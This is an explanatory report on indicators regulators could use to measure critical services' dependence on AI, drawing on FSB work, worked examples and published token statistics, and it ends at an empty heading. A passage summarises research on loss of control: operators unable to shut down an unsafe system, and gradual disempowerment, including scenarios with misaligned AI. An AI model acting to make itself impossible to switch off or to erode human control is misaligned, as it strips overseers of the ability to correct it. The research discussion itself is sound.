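# Measuring How Far Critical Services Depend on AI: Indicators for Regulators and Their Value as Early Warning

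## What dependence on AI is and when it becomes dangerous

Hospitals, banks, power grids and public offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of their work, and much of that AI comes from outside suppliers. Dependence on AI is how much service would be lost if the AI became unavailable, after people and backup systems had taken over what they could. Regulators worry about it most in critical functions, which are services such as payments, emergency dispatch or grid control whose interruption would quickly harm many people or other services.

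Much of the groundwork comes from finance. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions. A large majority of those authorities collect data on whether firms use AI, but few try to establish how much would stop working without it.

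Most of the AI systems discussed here are built around language models, programs that learned from huge amounts of text and can produce text, code or decisions in response to a request. A model reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text or other data, often a word or part of one. Providers usually meter and bill by the token. Many organisations never run a model themselves, and their software instead sends requests to another company's model through an API (application programming interface). An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Each use of a tool is a tool call, whether the agent looks up which hospital beds are free or reassigns one.

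AI companies automatically collect usage records, usually called provider telemetry, while running their services, but these records don't show everything. A hospital may buy scheduling software without knowing that it calls a third company's model in the background. Regulators would call that model company an "nth party", meaning an indirect supplier to the hospital.

### Adoption, intensity and dependence

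Adoption is whether an organisation uses AI at all. Deployment intensity is how much it uses AI, measured by volume, frequency or share of work. Dependence can differ widely from both, as two hypothetical cases show.

Suppose a hospital group has AI draft nine out of ten discharge letters, using millions of tokens a day. When the service stops one morning, doctors stay late to write the letters themselves, and 95% of the letters still go out. Now suppose an emergency dispatch centre uses AI for one short step in each call, matching a garbled address to a map, and uses a hundredth as many tokens as the hospital group. It retired its manual procedure two years ago. When the service stops, dispatchers can handle 40% of calls at the normal pace.

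The share of normal output that an organisation can keep up without the AI service is its fallback capacity. Writing F(t) for fallback capacity at time t after the AI stops, dependence is simply

D(t) = 1 − F(t)

which gives 5% for the letters and 60% for the dispatch centre. The t matters. Overtime can cover a gap for a day and not for a month, while a replacement supplier may be useless on the first day and fully working by the sixth week. A dependence figure without a duration attached doesn't mean much.

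Intensity of use is far easier to count than dependence, so in practice it serves as a proxy indicator, a stand-in for something nobody can observe directly. The two presumably often rise together, but dependence can also grow while usage stays flat, because the people who used to do the work retire or forget how. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a loop in which weakening skills make people lean on the AI more, which weakens their skills further. Employers can start the process early by no longer training people for tasks they expect AI to take over, a change that token counts would not register.

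### Four tests for a supplier

Financial regulators had a general method for judging outside suppliers, and they now apply it to AI. The Financial Stability Board set out the method's four parts in a December 2023 toolkit.

- Criticality is how badly a function would suffer if a particular AI service failed. For a bank, the board counts a service as critical if its failure could significantly impair the bank's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The answer differs between firms and changes over time.
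- Concentration is the degree to which many users rely on the same few providers or models.
- Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply another service, or people, could replace the AI service. The board adds that the replacement must not bring undue risks, since a rushed switch can do its own damage.
- Systemic relevance is whether a disruption would reach many institutions or the financial system as a whole. This depends partly on who the customers are. A supplier to ten small lenders matters less than a supplier to one bank that clears payments for everyone else.

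Systemic relevance isn't really independent of the rest: the board derives it from the other three, together with how fast the service can recover.

None of these is alarming alone. If every bank in a country uses the same model to summarise meetings, concentration is extreme, but an outage only disrupts the summaries. If one small insurer can't process claims without a model that nobody else uses, losing the model would seriously harm the insurer but not the country. A service can be critical to every large bank and still pose little danger if a tested alternative takes over within minutes. Large-scale harm requires a critical service that many important institutions share and can't replace in time. The tests therefore combine more like a product than a sum, and a regulator who averages the four scores will misjudge all three cases. The product rule has an exception because, as the toolkit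 points out, a provider may supply a mix of critical and non-critical services, and losing many of them at once can matter even where losing any one would not.

Substitutability is the test regulators have the least information about. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were evaluating it in depth for AI. Substitutability also depends on technical choices that a usage survey wouldn't detect. A closed model may tie its users to the vendor's infrastructure, whereas a firm can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and keep it on its own machines.

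### How dependence turns into serious harm

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a monoculture effect, in which hundreds of applications rely on the same model and inherit the same failure. Its example is a leading language model with a systematic bias, which distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time while every service appears to be running normally. Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to. A bank with a second model is protected if the first provider has an outage, but models with similar training data or architectures can still share the same flaw.

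Hacker and colleagues also criticise how the EU's AI Act identifies this risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). They argue that this threshold can miss a small model embedded in critical infrastructure and include a huge one that few institutions rely on. The criticism seems right for dependence, because dependence comes from where people have put a model, and training compute doesn't measure that.

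Failure can also spread from one service to another. Economists developed this older sense of systemic risk from the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the system. If an AI fault stopped card payments for two days, pharmacies couldn't sell medicines to customers without cash, even if the pharmacies had never used AI. A survey of AI use among pharmacies would have recorded no exposure for those that don't use it. Measuring a function's dependence therefore means also looking at the services it relies on.

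The remaining danger is that reliance becomes so deep that nobody can switch off a faulty or unsafe system. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI. In one failure they describe, an operator sees that a system should go offline but refuses to act because the organisation depends on it economically, operationally or politically. This can happen without the AI resisting. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that an organisation can be technically able to stop a system and still face strong pressure to keep it running, and that backup systems and staff who still know the work relieve this pressure. A bank that finds a security hole in its fraud-screening model on a Friday afternoon can realistically switch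 the model off only if it can screen payments some other way until Monday.

The same problem exists at the scale of a country. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI development. One is societal dependence, which Barnett rates as difficult to reverse. Dependence would matter somewhat less under his own plan, which would stop the training of more powerful models but leave existing ones running, so hospitals would keep the systems they have. It would be an obstacle if the dangerous model were already in service, or if rival states trusted each other's monitoring so little that they had to power down the chips.

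### Gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching version of this worry is the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the systems need them. An economy needs workers, who then have wages to spend, and a state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed does more than elections to keep these systems serving people, and that its effect is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

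If AI takes over most of the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper's closest historical evidence is the rentier state, whose rulers live off oil revenue rather than taxes and so have less reason to answer to citizens. Fixing one problem then causes another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households can buy food again, but the government gains leverage over citizens because it no longer depends on them for money and they now depend on it. None of this requires an AI that seeks power. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. If this continues, people eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and cannot regain it.

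The strongest reply is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes. He grants that wages may vanish but argues that people own the capital. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if AIs do earn, governments can tax them. Ownership is concentrated, so this points to a few people gaining most of the power, which is bad but different from everyone losing it. Those people would be the leaders of a few states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see if they were about to lose power, and few parties would need to coordinate. Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either require misaligned AI (systems that don't reliably pursue what people want from them) or end in concentrated power. He guesses that universal disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of those.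 He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be very good, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they leave out public resistance, conflict and reversal, which are common in the history of technology. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and push back. They answer that those with economic power would use it to wear down the resistance, though they assert this more than they show it.

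Davidson seems right that the last step, from most people losing influence to everyone losing it, lacks a concrete mechanism, but a regulator of hospitals or payments doesn't need that step. The reply's claim that society can respond as problems emerge matters more here. It assumes that somebody is measuring dependence and that going back will still be practical when problems appear. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. In its mathematical model, human capability drops abruptly once AI performance in a field passes a threshold, and after the AI is gone, skill returns orders of magnitude more slowly than it disappeared. A society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The figure of centuries depends on the model's assumptions and deserves little weight. It is more plausible that skill returns more slowly than it is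 lost, and researchers could test this. The paper proposes a modest remedy, "fire drills" in which people regularly do the work without AI.

### Why heavy use is not a fault in itself

There is also a good case that dependence can make services safer. The Financial Stability Board holds that concentration doesn't automatically create systemic risk and can strengthen resilience. A bank may reasonably judge that the market leader will run a critical service more safely than the bank itself or three weaker vendors together could. Extra suppliers also add complexity, which causes failures too. If an AI triage system misses fewer emergencies than tired staff do, a regulator who pushes hospitals to use it less will lead to more deaths.

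Deep dependence is not new. Every bank depends on electricity and telecommunications, and the Financial Stability Board's toolkit accepts that financial authorities may be able to leave these to their existing regulators. Hospitals can tolerate relying on the grid because they have generators and test them, and reliance on cloud computing is tolerable where contracts, backups and exit plans are in place. A high dependence figure is therefore a reason to check what safeguards exist, and dependence on AI often has fewer. A power cut is obvious within a second, whereas a model can produce wrong answers for weeks without anyone noticing, and a provider's update can change its behaviour overnight. In October 2025 the Board reported that financial firms appeared to make only limited use of generative AI in critical functions so far, but that judgement is more than a year old.

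### Three questions for any measure

A regulator would have to get token counts from the model providers. Only a hospital could find out whether its night shift can still work from paper, and it may never have tried.

Firms can game the figures they supply. A bank that wants to look less reliant on AI can move the same work into a vendor's software, which lowers its own API bill but leaves its dependence unchanged.

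An indicator's value as early warning also depends on its lead time, the interval between the warning and the harm. A count of serious outages gives almost no lead time, because the harm has already happened. A fall in the number of dispatchers who can work without the software might show up years before anyone needs them to do so.

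## Choosing critical functions and the indicators for each

A regulator can't measure dependence on AI everywhere, so it must first decide which functions to watch. It is best to start with services as the public receives them, such as an ambulance arriving or a wage reaching a bank account. A list of AI systems is a poor starting point because it omits models hidden inside purchased software and, for a large hospital, may include hundreds of tools that nobody would miss for a month.

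The regulator then needs to determine the longest tolerable interruption for each function, which is how long the service can stop before the harm becomes serious. For ambulance dispatch, it might be ten minutes. A benefits office might be able to stop for three weeks just after a payday but only for a day just before one, so the limit should be based on the worst time for an interruption.

Call this limit T, and call R the time it takes to bring the function back to an acceptable level without the AI service, using staff, a backup system or another supplier. If R is shorter than T, the function can lose its AI without serious harm. If R is longer, the regulator has found a dangerous dependence. The recovery also has to last. In terms of the fallback capacity F(t) defined earlier, the requirement is

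F(t) ≥ f for every t ≥ T, until the AI returns

where f is the lowest acceptable share of normal output. An office that copes on overtime for a week and then collapses fails this test, even though it recovered on the first day.

A limit in minutes or days only suits failures that somebody notices. If a model sends ambulances to the wrong streets all evening, the service keeps running, so nobody starts timing the failure. Functions that can fail this way need a second limit, on the number of wrong results.

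### Lists that already exist

Governments have already listed many critical functions. The EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 covers eleven sectors, including energy, health, drinking water and public administration. It gave member states until July 2026 to identify the organisations in those sectors that provide essential services.

Financial rules are more detailed, because they require firms to name particular operations. The terms vary by country, but *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), treats "critical operations", "important business services" and "critical or important functions" as equivalents. The UK's rules also supply the time limit by requiring banks and insurers to set an "impact tolerance" for each important business service, the most disruption that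 the service could tolerate. Where countries have adopted the Basel Committee's principles for operational resilience, banks also map the internal and external connections that each critical operation relies on.

A regulator can therefore borrow most of the functions and some of the limits. But the lists don't show where AI has entered a function, and a sector such as "health" is too broad to monitor as a single function. The limits also need checking, because firms usually set their own. A bank that allows itself a twelve-hour outage in a service its customers need back within two will look safe when measured against its own limit. Comparing the limits of similar firms would catch the worst cases.

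### What financial authorities collect

The most developed set of indicators for AI comes from the Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report. In early 2025 the board asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Surveys of firms are the most common method, followed by research using public data. Many authorities also use supervisory reporting, and some buy data from private providers. Others hold workshops or follow up with individual firms, which gives them more detail but is expensive and hard to repeat in the same form.

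The results of authorities' reporting exercises are difficult to compare. Some authorities use the definition of AI from the EU's AI Act or the OECD, others use their own, and a few have none. Most of the exercises are voluntary, so the firms that answer may not be typical. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a supplier's model and others as their own.

Fewer than half of the respondents collect monitoring data annually, and none collect it more often. With an annual survey, if a bank hands its fraud screening to a new model in February, the change might not appear in the figures until the following year.

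More frequent data exist, but they tend to be vague. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, published every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to within six months. The survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly. Patents are a worse indicator, because they would have led a regulator to conclude that not much was happening just when generative AI was spreading. The Financial Stability Board found that the largest US banks had filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of their applications levelled off over the last three years.

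The board proposes five criteria for better data:

- The data should bear on a specific vulnerability.
- They should represent firms of different types and sizes.
- They should follow shared definitions where these exist.
- They should arrive at regular intervals.
- Collecting them shouldn't cost more than the risk justifies.

Collecting data regularly makes it harder to keep costs low. Several authorities suggested cutting surveys to a few valuable questions. One authority got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey and credited its simple questions, which firms with little to report could finish quickly. A short list of critical functions also helps, because a regulator can ask about twelve functions far more often than about everything a bank does.

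### Direct and proxy indicators

The Financial Stability Board separates direct indicators, which measure a thing itself, from proxy indicators. Its direct indicators of adoption include the share of firms using AI and inventories of their AI uses, broken down by activity, type of AI and importance. Its proxies include patents, AI-related jobs and technology spending.

It then suggests indicators for five vulnerabilities, covering supplier dependence and concentration in the most detail. For cyber risk, authorities could count AI-related attacks and incidents, and for fraud and disinformation they could track cases and customer complaints. For model risk and governance, they could track supervisors' findings, AI's share of all the models a firm uses, and how far the firm has automated its decisions. The fifth vulnerability is that many firms might trade in the same direction because their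 models are alike. The board has no direct indicator for this, so it suggests counting the firms that use each popular model.

The label "direct" can mislead here, because a complete inventory of AI uses measures adoption directly but is only a proxy for dependence. Automation is probably the most useful general indicator, because a bank whose staff still approve every loan has people who know how to do it. If the bank fully automates approvals, its fallback capacity may begin to shrink long before anything fails.

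For supplier dependence, the board also matches indicators to the four tests from its toolkit and adds a preliminary row on how much firms rely on outside AI. The weak points in the right-hand column do not come from the board.

| What the regulator wants to know | Main indicators | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties implemented, that use pre-trained models or that run off the firm's premises; share of other third-party software that relies on AI | Firms may not know what is inside software they bought |
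| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical third-party AI applications; AI services in recovery plans and in maps of critical operations | Firms judge their own criticality |
| Concentration | Number of critical services from one provider or closely connected providers; market shares; exposure to particular countries | The regulator must combine data from many firms |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of rival services; cost and time of switching; number of competitors; number of firms using vertically integrated systems, where one company supplies several layers | Covers a switch to another AI service, but not to people |
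| Systemic relevance | Number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI; their share of the sector's assets | Treats minor support and total reliance alike |

Data on substitutability vary the most in quality. Anyone can look up model prices and benchmark scores, and a bank can't manipulate them, but they don't show whether the bank's own software would work with a rival model. An estimate of how long the bank would take to switch is more relevant and can give early warning, but it is easy to understate unless the bank has actually switched.

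The board's list doesn't include tokens or agent actions, although the intensity of AI use is among the things authorities said they want to examine next. The list also omits human fallback, which is a bigger problem. A payment service with three competing AI suppliers would score well on substitutability even if nobody on its staff could process a payment by hand. A fault common to all three models would then stop the service.

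### Why criticality is hard to assess

The Financial Stability Board says criticality is difficult to assess. An assessor has to understand how AI fits into a firm's operations and which providers, models and training data the whole sector shares. Surveys alone may not be enough. A few authorities ask firms to count their critical AI applications or rate the importance of each, but these methods tend to rely on the firm's own opinion. For example, UK firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, and an outsider can't easily check those ratings. Model companies could help identify what the sector shares, but surveys generally don't include them, and many are outside financial regulators' reach.

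The board's June 2026 draft offers a better method. It divides the materiality of an AI use, meaning its importance to the firm, into two parts that the firm can judge separately: how critical the operation is, and how much the AI matters to that operation. A critical payments operation might use AI only to sort documents, or it might be unable to run without AI. The FSB keeps materiality apart from risk, since an agent with a trivial job can still do great damage if it has access to sensitive data. The firm would lose almost nothing by switching that agent off, so it does not depend on the agent despite the risk.

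Materiality also changes. According to the draft, firms often try AI in unimportant work first, then extend it to critical operations as they gain confidence, and reassess it when they do. Regulators could therefore count the AI uses that firms move into critical operations each quarter, an indicator the draft doesn't propose. Each move should leave a dated decision in the firm's records, so the warning would come early, probably while the people who used to do the work are still there. The count would miss a tool that spreads gradually without a formal decision, and a firm could exploit that gap.

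The draft also partly fills the gap on human fallback. For highly material and risky uses, the FSB describes exit plans that may include switching to another AI provider or continuing manually. But it doesn't require anyone to report whether the manual option works. Its twelve practices are voluntary options for financial firms and don't require authorities to collect any new data.

The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, urged the board to stay with broad principles and not to let its examples become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). This has some merit, because a detailed form would soon be out of date. But if every bank defines materiality its own way, a regulator can't add up their answers. A compromise would be to standardise only a few items, such as the name of the function, its longest tolerable interruption and the time needed to restore it without AI.

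The same response also mentions, as follow-up work, an AI toolkit for supervisors that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published in May 2026. At the end of August, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). By October, the FSB had finalised its sound practices for the G20 and said that safe adoption of AI would stay on its agenda the following year, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026).

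### Measuring whole societies

Some researchers have tried to choose indicators for a whole country. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt a method from research on disasters, where planners often have to judge resilience before a shock and have few past shocks to learn from. They first define what they want to know and then look for measurable stand-ins. Their indicators fall into three groups:

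- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as an overstretched health system.
- Coping capacity covers what helps immediately after a shock, including emergency services and medical stockpiles.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, for instance training more cybersecurity staff.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, looking at attackers who use AI in cyberattacks or in chemical and biological attacks. The results depended heavily on the choice of indicator. Australia scored 100% for its epidemiology workforce in an international health security index, which required only one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. But in a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had held training for chemical or biological incidents in the past year. Six hospitals is a tiny sample, but the survey measures much more directly whether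 a hospital could cope. For the supply of cybersecurity professionals, they used the number of Australian developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. There are 1.8 million, but most of them presumably don't work in cybersecurity.

The trial also had no baseline, neither an ideal level nor comparable figures from other countries, so the researchers couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough. Monitoring each function separately largely avoids this problem, because the baseline is the longest interruption that function can tolerate. A dispatch centre that can tolerate ten minutes of interruption but needs an hour to recover is not resilient enough, however it compares with centres in other countries.

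The framework's main omission is dependence itself, because it covers only attacks that use AI. Gandhi and colleagues leave chronic over-reliance on AI and the loss of skills to future work. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur without a meaningful response from society, but found this definition, though precise, too hard to put into practice. Measuring dependence similarly requires estimating how a service would perform without AI. This is probably too hard for a whole country, but much easier for a single dispatch centre, which can try working without the software.

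The website *Tracking AI Influence* is broader still. It grew out of the gradual disempowerment argument and gathers metrics on AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, along with recent news. Influence differs from dependence, since AI could write most of a country's advertising and shape its tastes without any essential service failing if the AI stopped working. The site's stated aim doesn't include measuring how long a service could run without AI.

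*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly criticizes many proposals for tracking disempowerment for not separating uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write their code, programmers may just be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and other social science evidence to adoption figures. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, report that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose a formal model based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions.

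These broader projects may be the right way to study slow changes in who holds power. They are less useful to a regulator, because a rise in a national index doesn't show which hospital or bank to inspect.

### Ranking an insurer and a dispatch centre

The choice of measure matters a great deal. Suppose an insurer's marketing office uses 40 billion tokens a month, enough for ten million personalised letters at 4,000 tokens each, while an ambulance dispatch centre uses 200 million, or 2,000 tokens for each of 100,000 emergency calls. A ranking by tokens would put the marketing office first, with 200 times the dispatch centre's usage.

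The marketing office could stop for a week before the insurer suffered much, and it could switch to another model in two days. The dispatch centre could stop for only ten minutes. It has no manual procedure left, and its software vendor would need a day to connect another model. The dispatch centre would recover in half the time the marketing office needs, but its outage would last 144 times as long as it can tolerate, while the marketing office would have five days to spare.

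Suppose also that the insurer's model provider serves most of the insurance industry, and that the dispatch vendor runs 14 of the country's 20 dispatch centres on a single model. A regulator might then score the two functions from 1 (little concern) to 5 (serious concern) on each test.

| | Marketing office | Dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | 40 billion | 200 million |
| Longest tolerable interruption | 7 days | 10 minutes |
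| Time to restore service without the current AI | 2 days | 1 day |
| Criticality | 1 | 5 |
| Concentration | 4 | 4 |
| Difficulty of substitution in time | 1 | 5 |
| Systemic relevance | 1 | 4 |
| Product of the four scores | 4 | 400 |

The order reverses. The exact scores are debatable, and a product of 400 doesn't mean that the dispatch centre is a hundred times more dangerous. But it scores at least as high as the marketing office on every test, so no set of positive weights could put the marketing office first. Many real comparisons will be less clear. A payroll company that serves half the country might score higher on concentration but lower on criticality than a rural dispatch centre with its own software. The regulator then has to decide how to weigh delayed wages against delayed ambulances, and should state that choice instead of leaving it implicit in a formula.

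Once the dispatch centre is on the list, the regulator can choose indicators for it. For criticality, the centre could report the share of calls that pass through the AI step. For concentration, the vendor could report how many centres use the same model. For substitutability, the best figure is how long the last real switch between models took. The regulator should also add an indicator missing from the board's list, such as the number of dispatchers on each shift who have handled calls without the software in the past six months. For the marketing office, an occasional survey question is probably enough.

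Token counts are still useful here. If the dispatch centre's consumption rose from 200 million to 2 billion tokens a month while the number of calls stayed the same, the AI would probably have taken on new work, and the regulator would have reason to reassess the centre before the next survey.

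## Counting tokens and other measures of volume

The dispatch centre's token count could also rise tenfold because the software vendor moved to a model that writes out more reasoning before each answer, even if the centre's work stayed the same. To distinguish this from new work, a regulator has to know which tokens the meter counts.

### What the meter counts

When a hospital's software sends text to an AI model, the provider's system splits the text into tokens and counts them as input. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the system counts those as output. *The U.S. Needs A Generative AI Intensity Index* (New, Meyjes and Carson, 2025), a proposal from the US policy group SeedAI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic return these counts with every API response and that Google offers usage monitoring through its billing system. Most consumers still pay a flat subscription, but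 providers increasingly charge businesses by the token, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026). A business that buys directly from a provider therefore usually has a record of its own use.

Token counts depend heavily on what the provider includes. Suppose a benefits clerk asks ten questions about a claimant's file, which is 20,000 tokens long. The software sends the whole file again with each question, so the input totals 200,000 tokens, not counting the questions. From the second question on, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the file, and providers usually charge less for this "cached input". For each question, the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning that the clerk never sees, then a 300-token answer. Providers generally bill the reasoning as output.

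| What the count includes | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Visible answers only | 3,000 |
| Answers and hidden reasoning | 23,000 |
| Answers, reasoning and the file counted once | 43,000 |
| Everything, including cached input | 223,000 |

The largest count for the same ten questions is 74 times the smallest. Companies that publish totals rarely say which count they use. They also have to decide whether to include use by their own products, such as a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results.

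### The published series

Google publishes a broad series of token counts and a narrow one. The broad series covers all its products and all kinds of data, including images and sound. It rose from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024 to 480 trillion in April 2025, a figure Google announced that May, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects (2025). It reached 980 trillion in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion (1,300 trillion) by October, according to The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*. In May 2026 Google announced 3.2 quadrillion, according to Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), a Chinese article on the difficulty of counting tokens.

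The narrow series counts only what customers send directly to Google's own models through the API. Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, reported 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put the figure at about 22 billion, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion for the following quarter. At that rate, a month of customers' direct traffic roughly equals all the tokens Google processed in October 2025.

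OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API in October 2025, and by spring 2026 the company put the rate above 15 billion. Microsoft processed over 100 trillion tokens in the first quarter of 2025, half of them in the last month of that quarter.

The Chinese figures are the largest. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that daily use grew from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). ByteDance says it accounts for 180 trillion a day.

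The table converts these figures to a common daily rate, assuming 30-day months.

| Provider and scope | Date | Trillions of tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | April 2025 | 16 |
| | June 2025 | 33 |
| | October 2025 | 43 |
| | May 2026 | 107 |
| Google, customer API | Third quarter of 2025 | 10 |
| | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14 |
| | First quarter of 2026 | 23 |
| | Second quarter of 2026 | 32 |
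| | Third quarter of 2026 | 46 |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 9 |
| | Spring 2026 | 22 |
| Microsoft, Azure AI services | March 2025 | 1.7 |
| ByteDance, scope unclear | Mid-2026 | 180 |
| China, scope unclear | March 2026 | 140 |
| | June 2026 | 500 |

Comparing rows with different scopes can be misleading. In May 2026 Google's broad figure was almost four times its narrow one. Huxiu suspects that ByteDance and the Chinese government also use a broad definition, in which case ByteDance's 180 trillion should be compared with Google's 107 trillion rather than OpenAI's 22 trillion. It is also unsafe to infer that ByteDance has 36% of the Chinese market by dividing its 180 trillion by 500 trillion. A regulator who wants to measure concentration with tokens must first impose one definition on every provider.

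Even careful readers misreport token counts. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology, converted Google's 10 billion tokens a minute into an "annualized run rate" of 430 trillion, which is the amount for one month. New and colleagues date a total of almost a quadrillion tokens to April 2025, about twice what Google announced for that month.

### Why volume can rise without dependence

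Token volume is the product of three quantities:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

Only the number of users and the number of tasks per user have much to do with how much work passes through the AI. Suppose 400 people at a benefits office each give the AI 25 tasks a day, and each task takes 2,000 tokens. A year later, 500 people each give it 28 tasks a day, and the vendor has switched to a reasoning model that takes 10,000 tokens per task.

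| | Before | After | Growth | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 400 | 500 | ×1.25 | 11% |
| Tasks per user per day | 25 | 28 | ×1.12 | 6% |
| Tokens per task | 2,000 | 10,000 | ×5 | 83% |
| Tokens per day | 20 million | 140 million | ×7 | 100% |

Tokens rose sevenfold, but the number of tasks rose by only 40%, from 10,000 to 14,000 a day. The fivefold rise in tokens per task accounts for about 0.83 of the growth (ln 5 ÷ ln 7). The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. If the office could handle 90% of its cases without AI before the change and still can, its dependence has stayed at 10%.

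Token use can also fall while dependence rises. The following year, the vendor moves to a model that needs only 2,500 tokens per task, so daily volume falls from 140 million to 35 million. Meanwhile, the office disbands the team that knew how to process cases by hand, and its fallback capacity drops to 50%. A regulator tracking tokens would see use fall by three quarters in the same year that dependence rose fivefold.

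Tokens per task have in fact grown by factors like these. Interconnects estimated in May 2025 that reasoning models had lengthened some answers from hundreds of tokens to tens of thousands, and that a single query to a research agent used about a million. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. The Decoder concludes that Google's total mostly reflects computing effort and is a poor measure of real use or practical value.

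This criticism is right about what the total measures but may overstate how much of the growth came from reasoning. Google's total rose less than threefold between April and October 2025, but it would have risen at least 17-fold if every request had become 17 times longer. It had already grown about ninefold between April and December 2024, when reasoning models were still new. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the total rose about 2.5-fold. Monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 650 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 950 million in the second quarter of 2026. If the app's users were typical of all Google's products, which is doubtful, tokens per user would have risen by about two thirds. The public figures aren't detailed enough to tell whether people gave the AI more tasks or the tasks got longer.

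Token volume can also understate use. According to Interconnects, Google probably generates some search summaries once and shows them to thousands of people, so their tokens would be counted only once.

New models also distort token counts, because people rush to try them. Before the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026, it tested the model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API. Huxiu reports that the model consumed over 23 trillion tokens in less than a week, a fifth of all tokens on the platform. Presumably almost no one would have had serious problems if Zhipu had then withdrawn it.

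### What token counts can still show

Interconnects defends the totals, arguing that they show AI use growing across the whole industry, whichever model is ahead. The API figures are more convincing than the broad totals because customers usually pay for API tokens and have a reason not to waste them. Even so, some technology workers have run up their token counts, a habit known as "tokenmaxxing".

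Token counts for a single critical function are much more informative when the regulator also has the number of tasks. A dispatch centre knows how many calls it took, and its vendor knows how many went through the AI, so they can report the share of calls that used the AI and the tokens per call. A jump in tokens per call on the day of a model update probably has a technical cause, but if the rise is gradual and the software starts making new kinds of request, the AI may be taking over more of the dispatchers' work.

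Token rates also measure the load that a substitute would have to carry, which is perhaps their best use in monitoring dependence. In spring 2026, OpenAI's API was handling over 15 billion tokens a minute and Google's customer API about 16 billion. If OpenAI's service had failed and all its customers had turned to Google, Google's load would have almost doubled within minutes. In practice the customers would have spread across several providers, but those providers could still have run short of capacity. A bank that has a contract with a second provider and software that works with both may still have its requests turned away because other banks have switched at the same time. Regulators could therefore ask for peak tokens per minute in each critical function and compare the total with the capacity that backup suppliers have reserved, which could warn of a shortage long before an outage.

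### The Generative AI Intensity Index

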